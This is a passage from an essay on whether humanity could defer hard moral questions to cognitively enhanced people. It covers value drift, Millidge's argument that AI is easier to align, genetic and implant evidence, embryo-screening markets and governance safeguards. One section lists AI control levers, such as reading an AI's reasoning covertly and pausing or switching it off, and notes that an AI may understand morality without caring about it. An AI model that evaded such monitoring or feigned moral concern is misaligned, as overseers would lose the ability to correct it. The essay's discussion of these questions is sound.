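People who are undecided on a question in population ethics can learn a lot from enhanced philosophers, even if there is a 1% risk that enhancement has made the philosophers' values drift. But if people are 99.9% sure that mass killing is wrong, they should hardly change their minds when those philosophers disagree, because drift is a likelier explanation than a moral discovery. People can therefore benefit from deferring without giving up their firmest convictions. However, slaveholders were also very sure of their views, and it is hard to know which convictions deserve 99.9% confidence.

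### Millidge's comparison with AI

The main dispute is over how high the risk of drift would be. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans, unlike AI systems, as "pre-aligned", since the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. In their view, modestly enhanced people would keep the same emotions. Their minds would also not have to stay intact while growing millions of times larger, because they would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

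Beren Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. He points out that humans are already known to have the flaws people worry AI systems might have. Humans have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, some are capable of elaborate betrayals, and wealth and power tend to corrupt them.

1. **Understanding.** Developers know an AI's learning algorithm, its training data and what its training rewarded. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain. Genetic engineers control only the genome, so they would need to know how genes shape character, which Millidge considers at least as hard as predicting what an AI will learn from its data. Each experiment would also take about 20 years.
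2. **Monitoring.** Developers can read an AI's written reasoning or decode its internal signals, possibly without the AI being able to tell. Brain scanners detect only crude signals, and people know when they are in one.
3. **Environment.** Developers choose what an AI learns from and can test it in simulations. Children find their own sources of information, and often conclude the opposite of what an authority tries to teach them.
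4. **Time.** Developers can pause an AI, return it to an earlier state, or run copies of it through different training. Nobody can do this with a living brain.
5. **Correction.** Developers can adjust an AI's internal settings until bad behavior stops. Artificially stimulating a person's reward system would be much cruder.
6. **Variation.** Developers need to align only one AI, which they can then copy. Every enhanced person would be different, and even clones raised alike would probably vary.

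He also asks what anyone would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. People can switch off an AI, but imprisoning or "retraining" a tenth of a generation would be monstrous. He concludes that if humanity cannot align systems it can copy, pause and edit, it has no hope of aligning enhanced people. He grants that enhancement leaves more time to prepare, and that the first births would give 10 to 20 years' warning.

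### The replies to Millidge

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a note by an online writer called kh, answers him with reasons to prefer the human route. The main one is that similar creatures tend to have similar values. If a person's values depend fairly smoothly on how that person is built and raised, a slightly modified person in a slightly modified society should have values close to ours. An AI is built and raised differently from humans.

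Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that enhanced people would still have a childhood, a human body and the brain circuits for empathy. Each would still have only one pair of hands and a skull of limited size, could barely reprogram their own thinking, and couldn't do much without many other people. If a genetic variant turned out to make people callous, parents could avoid it in the next generation, though he thinks any such selection would need extreme caution.

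These replies claim that people who start close to the right values need less control, without disputing that developers have more control over AI. Parents can't inspect a child's mind or return it to an earlier state either, and most children still grow up thinking murder is wrong. Millidge's fourth, fifth and sixth points also don't apply to brain emulations, which people could pause, copy and edit.

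Millidge answers that human values don't come mainly from the brain. He thinks the ideals people would want in an AI come from culture and often oppose people's innate desires. Culture is largely written down, so language models can learn it, and he says they already understand contemporary morality very well. But understanding morality isn't the same as caring about it, since a successful con artist also understands what honest people expect.

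Another disagreement is about how many bad people a society can tolerate. A commenter on kh's note thinks it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. Even the psychopaths would want alignment solved, since an unaligned superintelligence would kill them too. AI systems are easier to copy and change than people, so a single careless project could ruin things for everyone. The commenter found Millidge's figure of 10% rather high.

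The two sides disagree partly because they have different plans in mind. Millidge describes 10 million births a year and IQs that could reach 300, while Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein. The similarity argument is much stronger for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because the argument relies on the change being small.

Millidge's best point may be that values drift even without enhancement. Our values differ greatly from those of nearly all past societies, which would see much of modern life as a moral decline. We call the change progress, but we have no neutral standard to check that against. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* similarly observed that a fast, permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause drift. If humanity waited 60 years without enhancement, its values would still change. A fair test for enhanced people is therefore whether their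 values would drift more than everyone else's.

### Genes that affect more than intelligence

Because of pleiotropy, the tendency of one genetic variant to affect several traits, selecting embryos for IQ could also change their personalities.

The largest collection of evidence on intelligence and personality comes from the psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones. They combined more than 1,300 studies of over 2 million people in 50 countries, according to the University of Minnesota. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports that agreeableness, the tendency to get along with others, had the weakest links to intelligence of the five main personality traits. Compassion, one of its two parts, had a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability, while politeness, the other part, tended to have small negative correlations with mental abilities. *Personality-Intelligence Relations*,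 which contains their full tables, gives a correlation of −0.29 between ability and an uneven temper.

The compassion result comes from 357,568 people, but most of them were probably participants in Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students. That survey is so large that Stanek and Ones published a second set of results without it, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*. Smaller studies have conflicting results. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychology studies, found that IQ had a correlation of 0.12 with both agreeableness and empathy. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* found a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness.

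Strong enhancement could turn correlations of this size into noticeable changes. A gain of 50 IQ points is 3.3 standard deviations. If raising intelligence directly raised compassion, and the correlation of 0.26 held at every level, an average person would move to about the 81st percentile for compassion. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of −0.24 would move them to about the 21st percentile for agreeableness. Present data can't show which estimate is more accurate, because a correlation between two traits doesn't show that changing one would change the other.

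Research on moral values is just as mixed. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes two studies in which more intelligent people placed less weight on every kind of moral concern measured. The correlations were around −0.25 for concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity, and nearly −0.2 for care and equality. But PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports that, among more than 15,000 Australians, more intelligent people tended to value benevolence more, although the links were weak. Both sets of results rely on self-reports, and someone who gives "care" a lower score on a questionnaire may still treat people well.

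Genetic studies are better evidence of what embryo selection would do. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues used data from about 270,000 people to estimate how much the genetic variants that influence intelligence also influence various disorders. The genetic correlation with intelligence was about −0.36 for ADHD, −0.27 for symptoms of depression, −0.21 for schizophrenia and +0.25 for autism.

Suppose that selection raises IQ by 30 points, or three standard deviations of its genetic part, and that common variants explain an eighth of the variation in the risk of autism and of ADHD. The standard model of disease risk then predicts that autism would rise from 2% of children to almost 4%, while ADHD would fall from 5% to 2%. Selecting for one trait can therefore considerably change others, although neither of these conditions is a defect of values. Parents could offset such changes by including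 the other traits in the genetic score they select on, though IQ would then rise less. They can't yet do this for honesty or ruthlessness, because researchers have no good genetic scores for either.

Benson-Tilsen argues that even his target of seven standard deviations is only slightly outside the natural range. If 10,000 variants each have an even chance of being favorable, a person at seven standard deviations would have about 5,350 favorable variants, and a person at six would have about 5,300. He finds it strange to suppose that 50 more would suddenly cause serious psychological problems.

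The gap is probably larger than that. Natural geniuses owe part of their ability to luck outside their genes, while an enhanced person would need nearly all of the gain to come from genes. If the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 10 points, a person who naturally reached six standard deviations above the mean would have about 5,200 favorable variants on average. Enhancing someone to seven would take about 5,525, which is still only 55% of the total. His argument therefore holds fairly well, but the enhanced person would be much further from anyone who has ever lived than his figures imply.

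### Being cleverer than everyone else

Enhanced people's values might also drift because of how they live. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that they may become enamored of their own abilities and stop listening to advice. They could also become too confident about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Teachers and parents might find it harder to pass on values to a child who can out-argue them. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another.

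His earlier essay on the benefits of enhancement describes how this could begin in childhood. A very clever child may notice that adults only pretend to follow their own rules, and lose faith in society. Other children may bully the child, and school may be stifling. Some of these children may later want to change the world alone, without anyone's permission. Benson-Tilsen suspects that such experiences push some people into dangerous AI research, and says the share could be 4% or 40%. He expects enhancement to reduce the problem if it produces enough clever children to keep each other company.

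There is some evidence that upbringing and education influence how intelligence affects people's attitudes. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* studied cognitive ability and trust in others in a British sample of 24,140 people. More able people tended to be more trusting, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting* reports that the link was about half as strong among those who had grown up with disadvantages such as unemployed parents. In research on Minnesota families, the link between intelligence and less conventional values depended on going to college, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (2026).

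These studies covered ordinary people, and trust isn't the same as goodness. Still, they make it unlikely that genes alone would determine the values of enhanced people. An enhancement program would have to plan childhoods as carefully as genomes, and whoever planned them would strongly influence the answers the children later gave.

Working as a philosopher could distort someone's values. *Value drift threat models* observes that people care about many things, such as fun, that they leave out when they write moral philosophy, because they have to justify every thought to others. Enhanced people who spent decades on formal ethics might stop caring about whatever they couldn't put into an argument. This could happen to ordinary philosophers too, but enhanced ones might have more influence over the future.

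### Who chooses enhancement

The first people to use a controversial technology are rarely typical. Benson-Tilsen warns that adults who enhance themselves may be unusually reckless, selfish or overconfident. Parents who choose enhancement for their children may be more enthusiastic about technology than most people, or want recruits for a cause. A government that forced citizens to be enhanced might also force them to do other things. Enhanced people might become hostile if the public persecuted them.

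This selection effect should weaken as the technology becomes ordinary. In vitro fertilization was highly controversial when the first baby was born in 1978, and more than 10 million people have since been born that way. But an urgent program would depend on the first generation of enhanced people, in whom the effect would be strongest.

Parents could also choose personality traits directly. A commenter on kh's note, who favors genetic enhancement, expects to support some adjustment within the normal range but thinks it is more dangerous than raising IQ. Parents may not understand what an extreme score on a trait would mean, and some parents or governments may want obedient children, who as philosophers would be of little use for questioning present views.

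### Implants and emulation

Doctors already change people's brains in ways that can affect what those people care about. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into a chosen region, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2015 a German team led by C. J. Lewis reported that, a year after such surgery, six of 27 patients said their personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers said the patient's personality had changed. People may therefore be poor judges of how they themselves have changed.

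In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who suddenly became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash after having electrodes implanted in his brain for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favorites. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation made him manic, but without it he was confined to bed. His doctors switched it off so that he could decide with a clear mind, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

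The doctors let the man decide with the stimulation switched off, as the definition of drift implies they should, since drift depends on what people would have endorsed beforehand. They could do this because the device could be turned off, whereas an embryo's genes could not be switched off later to ask the person again.

It is unclear how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. In a 2018 review, Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues found that the ethical debate about this rested on very little direct evidence. Parkinson's disease and its drugs also change personality, and so can relief at being able to move again. The electrodes go into regions involved in movement and mood, so an implant designed to improve reasoning might have quite different effects.

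Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation the method most likely to cause value drift. An emulation that missed some of the brain's chemistry could preserve someone's memories and reasoning but get their emotions slightly wrong. Scanning would have destroyed the original brain, so no one could compare the two. Friends might notice a large error, but they probably wouldn't notice if the person cared slightly less about strangers.

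A brain injury can change someone's values without lowering their intelligence. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions, often leaves people's IQ intact. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with such damage, who were much more willing than others to approve of personally harming one person to save several.

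An emulation with a similar defect might be brilliant, sincere and untroubled by the plan to replace humanity with digital minds. But the defect wouldn't prove the plan wrong. Some philosophers think the usual horror at harming one person to save several is mistaken. People couldn't tell whether the emulation had lost something important or got rid of a bias without answering one of the questions they had deferred.

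### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which he defines in *Humanity's End* (2010) as improving people's abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He thinks much of what people value depends on their being human. For example, spectators care about a marathon, even though any car could finish it faster, because they can imagine themselves running it. A radically enhanced person might lose interest in human achievements and in their own earlier projects and relationships.

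In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that being glad of a change afterward doesn't show that the change was good. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people turn into emotionless duplicates who are content and have no wish to go back. Their contentment gives nobody else a reason to join them. An enhanced person's approval of their new values would be equally weak evidence that the enhancement was good.

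Bostrom's use of Lewis's theory is the best reply. Our present values include curiosity and a willingness to be changed by experience, so they aren't a fixed list of human pleasures. That means a person can want now to become someone who cares about things they can't yet imagine. Children change in this way when they grow up, and few adults regret losing interest in their toys or would say that growing up destroyed their values. The film's duplicates are different because no human who understood the change in advance would have wanted it.

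That reply works better for gradual changes than for sudden ones, because a person who changes gradually can stop and reconsider. Agar's argument also applies mainly to adults. Someone enhanced as an embryo has no earlier life to lose interest in, though their values could still differ from their parents'.

Deferral depends more on whether enhanced people would still care about everyone else than on whether they would keep their personal interests. A researcher might willingly give up an interest in marathons to help humanity survive. But if Agar is right that values depend on one's abilities, the same researcher might find ordinary people's concerns as dull as a toddler's, which would affect the researcher's advice.

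### Whether moral enhancement should come first

In a 2008 article, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous unless people also became morally better. They expected it to speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. Great harm is easier to do than great good, so even a few malicious people could cause a catastrophe. Human moral instincts developed in small groups and do little to make people care about strangers or the distant future. Persson and Savulescu therefore called for urgent research into moral enhancement, which aims to help people live together in "more peaceable, generous, and just ways" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Human Enhancement*).

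Suppose, for example, that one person in 10,000 is intelligent enough to design a deadly virus and that one in a million would want to. If the two traits are unrelated, about one person in the world has both. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would increase that to about 26 people.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry between harm and help, but concludes that extra intelligence favors good outcomes because good outcomes take more understanding. Which conclusion is right depends on whether many people can already cause a catastrophe. If they can, more intelligence would mainly help those trying to prevent one, but if most people are just short of being able to, it would bring them closer.

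One strong reply from critics is that moral enhancement would also take a great deal of scientific research, since nobody yet knows how to make people reliably kinder or fairer. If cognitive enhancement is too dangerous because it speeds up science, it isn't clear how humanity should get that research done. The philosopher John Harris also objects that the best moral enhancement is better reasoning about right and wrong, and that biological tampering with motives could take away the freedom to choose badly, which gives choosing well its worth.

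Early candidates for moral enhancement have not been encouraging. Persson and Savulescu discussed the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting. In 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin also made Dutch men favor other Dutch people over foreigners. Later research has cast doubt on many oxytocin results, so both effects may be weaker than first reported.

Moral enhancement also raises a problem for deferral, because its designers must decide what counts as morally better. Increasing empathy might lead enhanced people to favor those whose suffering is easy to see over future generations. Increasing concern for total welfare might make the plan to replace humanity more attractive to them. Giving philosophers either trait would therefore partly settle the questions they were enhanced to study. A program could more safely select only for traits that are considered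 good under nearly every moral theory, such as honesty and an aversion to cruelty.

### Safeguards

Yudkowsky and Soares think they could manage the risks if the people they enhanced were already visibly altruistic, were enhanced slowly, and worked in a well-designed institution. Other writers also suggest mixed groups and limits on authority.

**Small steps** in enhancement let people see the effects of each one before taking the next. Benson-Tilsen thinks that gradually adding favorable genetic variants, implanted connections or transplanted neurons would change people fairly smoothly, whereas nobody knows which change might make an AI far more capable. Kh adds that slow change gives people and governments more time to think about each improvement.

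Small steps protect better against random errors than against a consistent bias. If each of ten steps moves people's values by one unit in a random direction, the average distance from the start is about three units. If every step moves them in the same direction, the distance is ten units, and each group may approve of the next because the difference between them is small. People would need to compare each group's values with the original values as well as with the previous group's. With genetic methods, each step would take about 20 years, and there may not be enough time for that.

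**Selecting for altruism** works better with adults than with embryos. A program could raise thousands of enhanced people and later choose its philosophers from those who had behaved well for decades. However, anyone who wanted power would have a reason to seem altruistic, and clever people would be better at pretending. Good behavior without power is also weak evidence of how someone would behave with power, as Millidge's point about corruption implies.

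**Mixed groups** make it less likely that everyone's values will drift the same way. The commenter who would tolerate 1% psychopaths says he would be comfortable handing the future to about ten clones of himself, enhanced by two to four standard deviations. Each would have different genetic edits, so a side effect of one edit would not appear in all of them. But the clones would all share his blind spots, so people from different families and cultures, enhanced by different methods, would probably be better. The group should also include unenhanced people, who could notice if the others had all changed in the same way.

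The safety of a group of enhanced people depends on how it makes decisions as well as on who its members are. Suppose that 10% of enhanced people have badly corrupted values, as in Millidge's example, and that a program picks ten at random. Majority decisions would be fairly safe, because the chance that at least six members are corrupted is about 1 in 7,000. But if any member could do irreversible harm alone, the group would be very dangerous, because there is a 65% chance that at least one is corrupted. The 1 in 7,000 figure assumes that each member's values are corrupted independently. If a shared upbringing had a 1% chance of corrupting everyone, a majority vote would not reduce that risk.

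**Reversible authority** addresses the original dilemma most directly. Enhanced people could advise on anything, but nobody would act irreversibly on their advice until others had checked the reasoning and separately enhanced groups had reached the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's first rules for Coherent Extrapolated Volition similarly made it easier for a distant future self to stop an action than to start one.

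Under this rule, people would not carry out the plan to replace humanity, but they wouldn't have to declare it wrong. They could keep studying it for a thousand years, and the digital minds that might exist one day would lose little. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand-year delay would put about one in five million of them out of reach.

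The rule protects people much less when the advice is about how to build a superintelligence. They might never be able to undo that decision, and they would have to approve a design that only enhanced people fully understood.

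## Who would be enhanced, and with what authority

Approving a superintelligence that only enhanced people understood would require a lot of trust in them, which would depend partly on who they were and how they came to be enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a small group, Benson-Tilsen would let anyone take part, and the companies that now sell embryo screening serve whoever can pay.

### A chosen group

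In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" made up of people who are already visibly altruistic. Embryos have no record of altruism, so a genetic program would have to choose the parents and then wait to see what the children were like.

This approach would also require enhancing many more children than the number of researchers needed. In the American study of gifted children, 27 of 563 participants, or about 5%, had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences by age 48. If enhanced children chose their careers freely and in similar proportions, producing 100 such scholars would take about 2,100 births, and only some of the 100 would be philosophers.

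Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but they think preventing one would be far easier than controlling a superintelligence. Whoever selects the people to be enhanced also gains power. A government looking for altruists would probably choose people who share its idea of the good.

### Open access

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that restricting enhancement to good people would be ethically fraught and largely infeasible. Companies already sell embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, and the same DNA data can be used to predict IQ. A government that reserved IQ prediction for approved families would have to stop everyone else from running one more calculation on data they already had. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think an inventor must share a new method at once, and he expects equal access only after the expensive early stages. But he thinks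 hoarding the method would justifiably cause a lot of conflict.

Opening enhancement to everyone could produce far more enhanced people than restricting it to a chosen group. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, roughly 2% of them through IVF. If strong enhancement were available and every IVF patient chose it, about 72,000 enhanced babies would be born each year. If 30% of all parents chose it, the number would be more than a million.

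IVF patients and technology enthusiasts would probably be the first to use enhancement, and their children would grow up before most other enhanced children. Benson-Tilsen worries that society might trust this early group too much, and that its members might wrongly persuade everyone to let them build general AI. Unenhanced people might also stop believing they have any say in the future, and their values might weaken as a result. That would make deferral harder, because it relies on ordinary people to keep the important decisions open for decades.

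### The market

Prices for embryo screening vary widely. Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (NPR, 2026) reports that screening can cost as much as $50,000. It lists Nucleus and Herasight as companies that predict IQ, while Orchid Health predicts only health. Parents must also pay for IVF. According to Live Science (2026), a single cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, doesn't cover it.

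The benefit to parents is modest. Komando cites an outside analysis estimating that Nucleus's best embryo would have an advantage of about 5 IQ points over an average one. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told the company to change ads suggesting it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for disease, and says that choosing embryos for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

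By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. NPR reports that this had led to dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. Nobody can yet sell strong enhancement, so none of these children has had it.

Even small IQ gains would change who is at the top if only some families could afford them. Suppose the richest tenth of families raise their children's average IQ from 100 to 105, while everyone else's stays at 100. Their children would make up 24% of the people with IQs above 145. If they could buy 30 points, that share would be 93%. A council of the world's best philosophers would then consist almost entirely of rich people's children, even if it chose its members purely on ability.

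A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* expects wealthy people to get access first and prices to fall later. They call wide access in the long run a big part of the social contract around this technology. Many Americans still can't afford IVF 48 years after the first IVF birth, which gives some reason to doubt that access will become wide.

### Accuracy for different ancestries

Free screening would still help some families more than others, because most of the data behind polygenic scores come from people of European ancestry. Scores often rely on variants that lie near the ones that affect the trait, and in another population the two may appear together less often.

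*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* measured this loss for 52 traits. The second column below gives the remaining predictive power relative to that in people of European ancestry. The third applies those figures to a score with an R² of 0.20, close to the best commercial claim. The expected gain falls more slowly than predictive power because it depends on the square root of R².

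| Ancestry | Predictive power remaining | Expected gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| European | 100% | 7.3 IQ points |
| South Asian | 51% | 5.2 |
| East Asian | 37% | 4.4 |
| African | 24% | 3.6 |

These are averages over many traits, and the scores did worse on behavioral and social traits than on more biological ones. A July 2026 review, *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, similarly reports losses of about 80% in African-ancestry groups. However, the developers of one commercial IQ score found smaller losses when they tested it on American children. Its effect was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59% as large in East Asian Americans. By those figures, both groups would gain 4 to 5 IQ points.

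A program that began with today's data would therefore benefit people of European ancestry most, and repeated selection would widen the gap. Larger studies in other populations could fix much of this, but they would take years. If the program started sooner, people of European ancestry would be overrepresented among those answering the deferred philosophical questions.

### Public attitudes

Surveys find strong support for screening embryos for disease and much less for screening them for intelligence. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,427 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, race and ethnicity. In the survey, 72% approved of people using polygenic embryo screening. Approval was 81% for cancer screening but only 37% for intelligence screening, with another 23%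 unsure about the latter.

About 30% said they would probably or definitely consider having IVF just to use the screening. If someone else paid for the IVF, the median respondent with any interest in the screening would pay at most $1,000 for it, a sixth of what Nucleus charges.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,438 Singaporeans for *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, asking each about one of three services: embryo selection, gene editing or a course to prepare for university entrance exams. Respondents were asked to imagine that the service was free, that 10% of the population already used it, and that it would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. They then said how likely they were to use it. The table shows how many put the likelihood above 50%, alongside results from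 an earlier American survey.

| Service | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 58% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 47% | 28% |
| Exam preparation | 78% | 68% |

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that the American survey had a representative sample of 6,823 people, but warns that high approval in such surveys may reflect first impressions. In a smaller experiment, Furrer and colleagues found that people who read about possible concerns before giving their opinion were less approving and more uncertain.

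People may also act differently from how they say they would. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits like* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in the United States and China. Most were more comfortable testing for disease than for low IQ, but the difference largely disappeared when they saw the test results and had to pick an embryo. Dolan's *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (2026) reports that the 1,467 Americans in the study avoided embryos at high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as those at high risk of heart disease.

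Public opinion can change quickly. Most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth, according to BioEdge (2025). Strong enhancement might likewise become acceptable once people had met healthy enhanced children.

The questions in all of these surveys were about what parents should be able to do or what respondents would do as parents. None were about whether enhanced people should settle moral questions for everyone else, and a person can want a more intelligent child without wanting other people's enhanced children to decide humanity's long-term future.

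### Children with a job waiting for them

A child cannot agree before birth to become one of humanity's philosophers. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR he worried that parents would think, "We paid for you to be smart," and blame a child who did badly at school. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns, in its discussion of disease screening, that scores could lead parents to restrict a child's opportunities. The pressure could be much greater if adults believed human survival depended on the child's work.

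Enhanced children might also no longer be needed for the work by the time they grow up. Haining and colleagues mention the worry that they could become "yesterday's children" when a better technology arrives. A child born in 2035 to solve alignment might still be in primary school when someone builds a superintelligence, or might reach adulthood just as a more heavily enhanced generation starts school.

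Defenders can reply that parents already shape children for their own purposes. They have children so that someone will inherit the farm, continue their religion or care for them in old age, and most people don't think this wrongs the child. There is also a medical precedent. In 2000 an American couple had a son, Adam Nash, after choosing an embryo whose tissue matched that of their seriously ill daughter. Doctors used blood from his umbilical cord to treat her. His parents could want him to save his sister and still love him for his own sake.

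For embryo selection, the reply is further supported by what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If the parents had chosen another embryo, this child would never have existed, so it is hard to say that the choice made the child worse off. Gene editing is different because the same embryo could have developed without the edits. Someone harmed by an edit's side effect could reasonably complain that they would have been healthier without the edit.

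Neither point justifies what happens after birth. Adam Nash's donation used cord blood that doctors would otherwise have thrown away, whereas a career in alignment would take up much of a person's life. Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, that parents should choose the child with the best prospects, doesn't help either, because it concerns the child's own life. An embryo likely to become a brilliant but miserable philosopher would be a poor choice under that principle, however useful the philosopher might be to others.

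A fair test is whether the adults would support an enhanced child who decided to become a baker. If they would, the child's position is not very different from that of other children with ambitious parents. But a program that passed this test could never count on enough of the children becoming researchers, so it would have to create many more people than it needed.

Enhanced children might also face bullying or threats. Keeping their identities private would protect them, but the public would have a strong interest in knowing which of its advisers, judges and politicians were enhanced. A program could keep children's records private and require disclosure only from adults who sought public authority, though some would probably avoid public roles as a result.

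### Proofs and values

People accept mathematical results they can't understand because somebody else can check them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map on a flat surface, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Some mathematicians were uneasy because no person could check them all by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the whole argument, so people can now accept the theorem with very little trust in Appel and Haken.

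Anyone with the training can also check some results in moral philosophy, such as Arrhenius's proof that certain conditions in population ethics conflict. But the proof doesn't show which condition to give up. An enhanced philosopher might recommend giving up the one that forbids replacing a small, happy population with an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living, and no proof-checking program could confirm that this was right.

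Similarly, a surgeon knows better than the patient how likely an operation is to succeed, but the patient decides whether six more months of life are worth the pain. Enhanced people could be excellent judges of how digital minds work or what a policy would cause, and others could test some of their claims by experiment. Whether a policy's results are worth having is a different kind of question, and nobody has a comparable record of success in answering it.

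Enhanced people might be better at these questions too, and someone with no settled view would be sensible to give their opinion extra weight. But being right doesn't give a person authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argued that it is a fallacy to infer "she should be in charge" from "she knows best". He thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are. Citizens do obey judges and central bankers who know more than they do, but elected governments appoint those officials, the law limits their powers, and a later government can replace them or change the law.

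### Rivalry between states

If only one country had enhanced people, others might see its program as a threat. They would have about twenty years to respond, because that is how long enhanced babies take to become researchers. A rival could use that time to start its own program or try to build superintelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that governments might speed up AI development if another country pursued enhancement without sharing it. That would undermine the pause in AI development that enhancement depends on.

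Benson-Tilsen adds that countries might quarrel over enhancement and become less able to agree on AI. If most governments opposed enhancement, those that allowed it might also be the most willing to ignore an AI treaty.

Public attitudes and laws would affect who was enhanced first. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested Singapore or Costa Rica, which might interfere little with a large investment. Singaporeans are more willing than Americans to use genetic technology, but Haining and colleagues report that Singapore currently bans polygenic embryo screening and the clinical use of gene editing. They add that a ban could lead people to seek treatment abroad, which only the affluent could afford.

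Sharing the method with every country would reduce the incentive to race. But it would also give the method to governments that might use it to breed loyal officials or weapons designers, and nobody could then limit enhancement to a carefully chosen team. An international team might reassure rivals more, but each government would want its own people on it and might expect them to report back.

### Advice, public reasons and vetoes

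The mildest arrangement would make enhanced people advisers and leave existing governments in charge. But this would return the decision to people who, according to the first premise of the argument for deferral, can't answer these questions reliably. If governments always followed the advice, the advisers would rule in practice, and if governments followed it only when they already agreed, humanity would have gained very little from waiting decades.

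Under the stricter standard of public justification, the advisers would have to give reasons that other people could follow and reasonably accept. This would expose some bad arguments and help with Estlund's objection, since people would be accepting the reasons and not just the speaker. But humanity could not act on conclusions that ordinary people couldn't follow, which may include the ones that made enhancement worthwhile.

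Long arguments would be especially hard to check. If a reader judges each step correctly 99% of the time, the chance of judging them all correctly is 67% for an argument with 40 steps and 2% for one with 400. Teams could divide up the checking, as mathematicians do. But enhanced people might be exceptionally persuasive, so public agreement would be weaker evidence than usual that an argument was sound. Paying other enhanced people to argue the opposite side would help, though it would require more enhanced people and time.

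A democratic veto would let the public block any irreversible step. Suppose that enhanced people judge a plan correctly 90% of the time and the public 60% of the time, and that the two groups' mistakes are unrelated.

| Who must approve | Chance of approving a good plan | Chance of approving a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 60% | 40% |
| Enhanced people | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 54% | 4% |

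The veto cuts the chance of approving a bad plan from 10% to 4%, but it also blocks nearly half of the good ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff for decisions about the galaxies, since blocking a good plan only delays it. The veto would work badly if mistaken advisers could keep proposing the same plan. If each vote were independent, the public would reject a bad plan five times in a row only 8% of the time.

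Delay is more dangerous when the decision is about superintelligence. If the AI pause had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, there would be about a 10% chance that somebody built a superintelligence before a ten-year public debate ended. Giving every country a veto would be slower still. If each of 193 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a plan would have only a 14% chance of passing.

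Governments could also ask enhanced people only to solve alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares mainly intend, and let everyone else decide what goals an aligned superintelligence should have. The authority of enhanced people is easiest to defend under this arrangement. But it would leave population ethics and the other questions of value to unenhanced people, which Wei Dai's plan was meant to avoid.

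## Relying on AI to answer the questions

Humanity could also leave the deferred questions to AI. AI can already write philosophy, whereas children born with enhanced cognition would need twenty years to grow up. There are at least four proposals for using AI this way, and they differ mainly in how much people would have to trust it.

### Four ways to use AI

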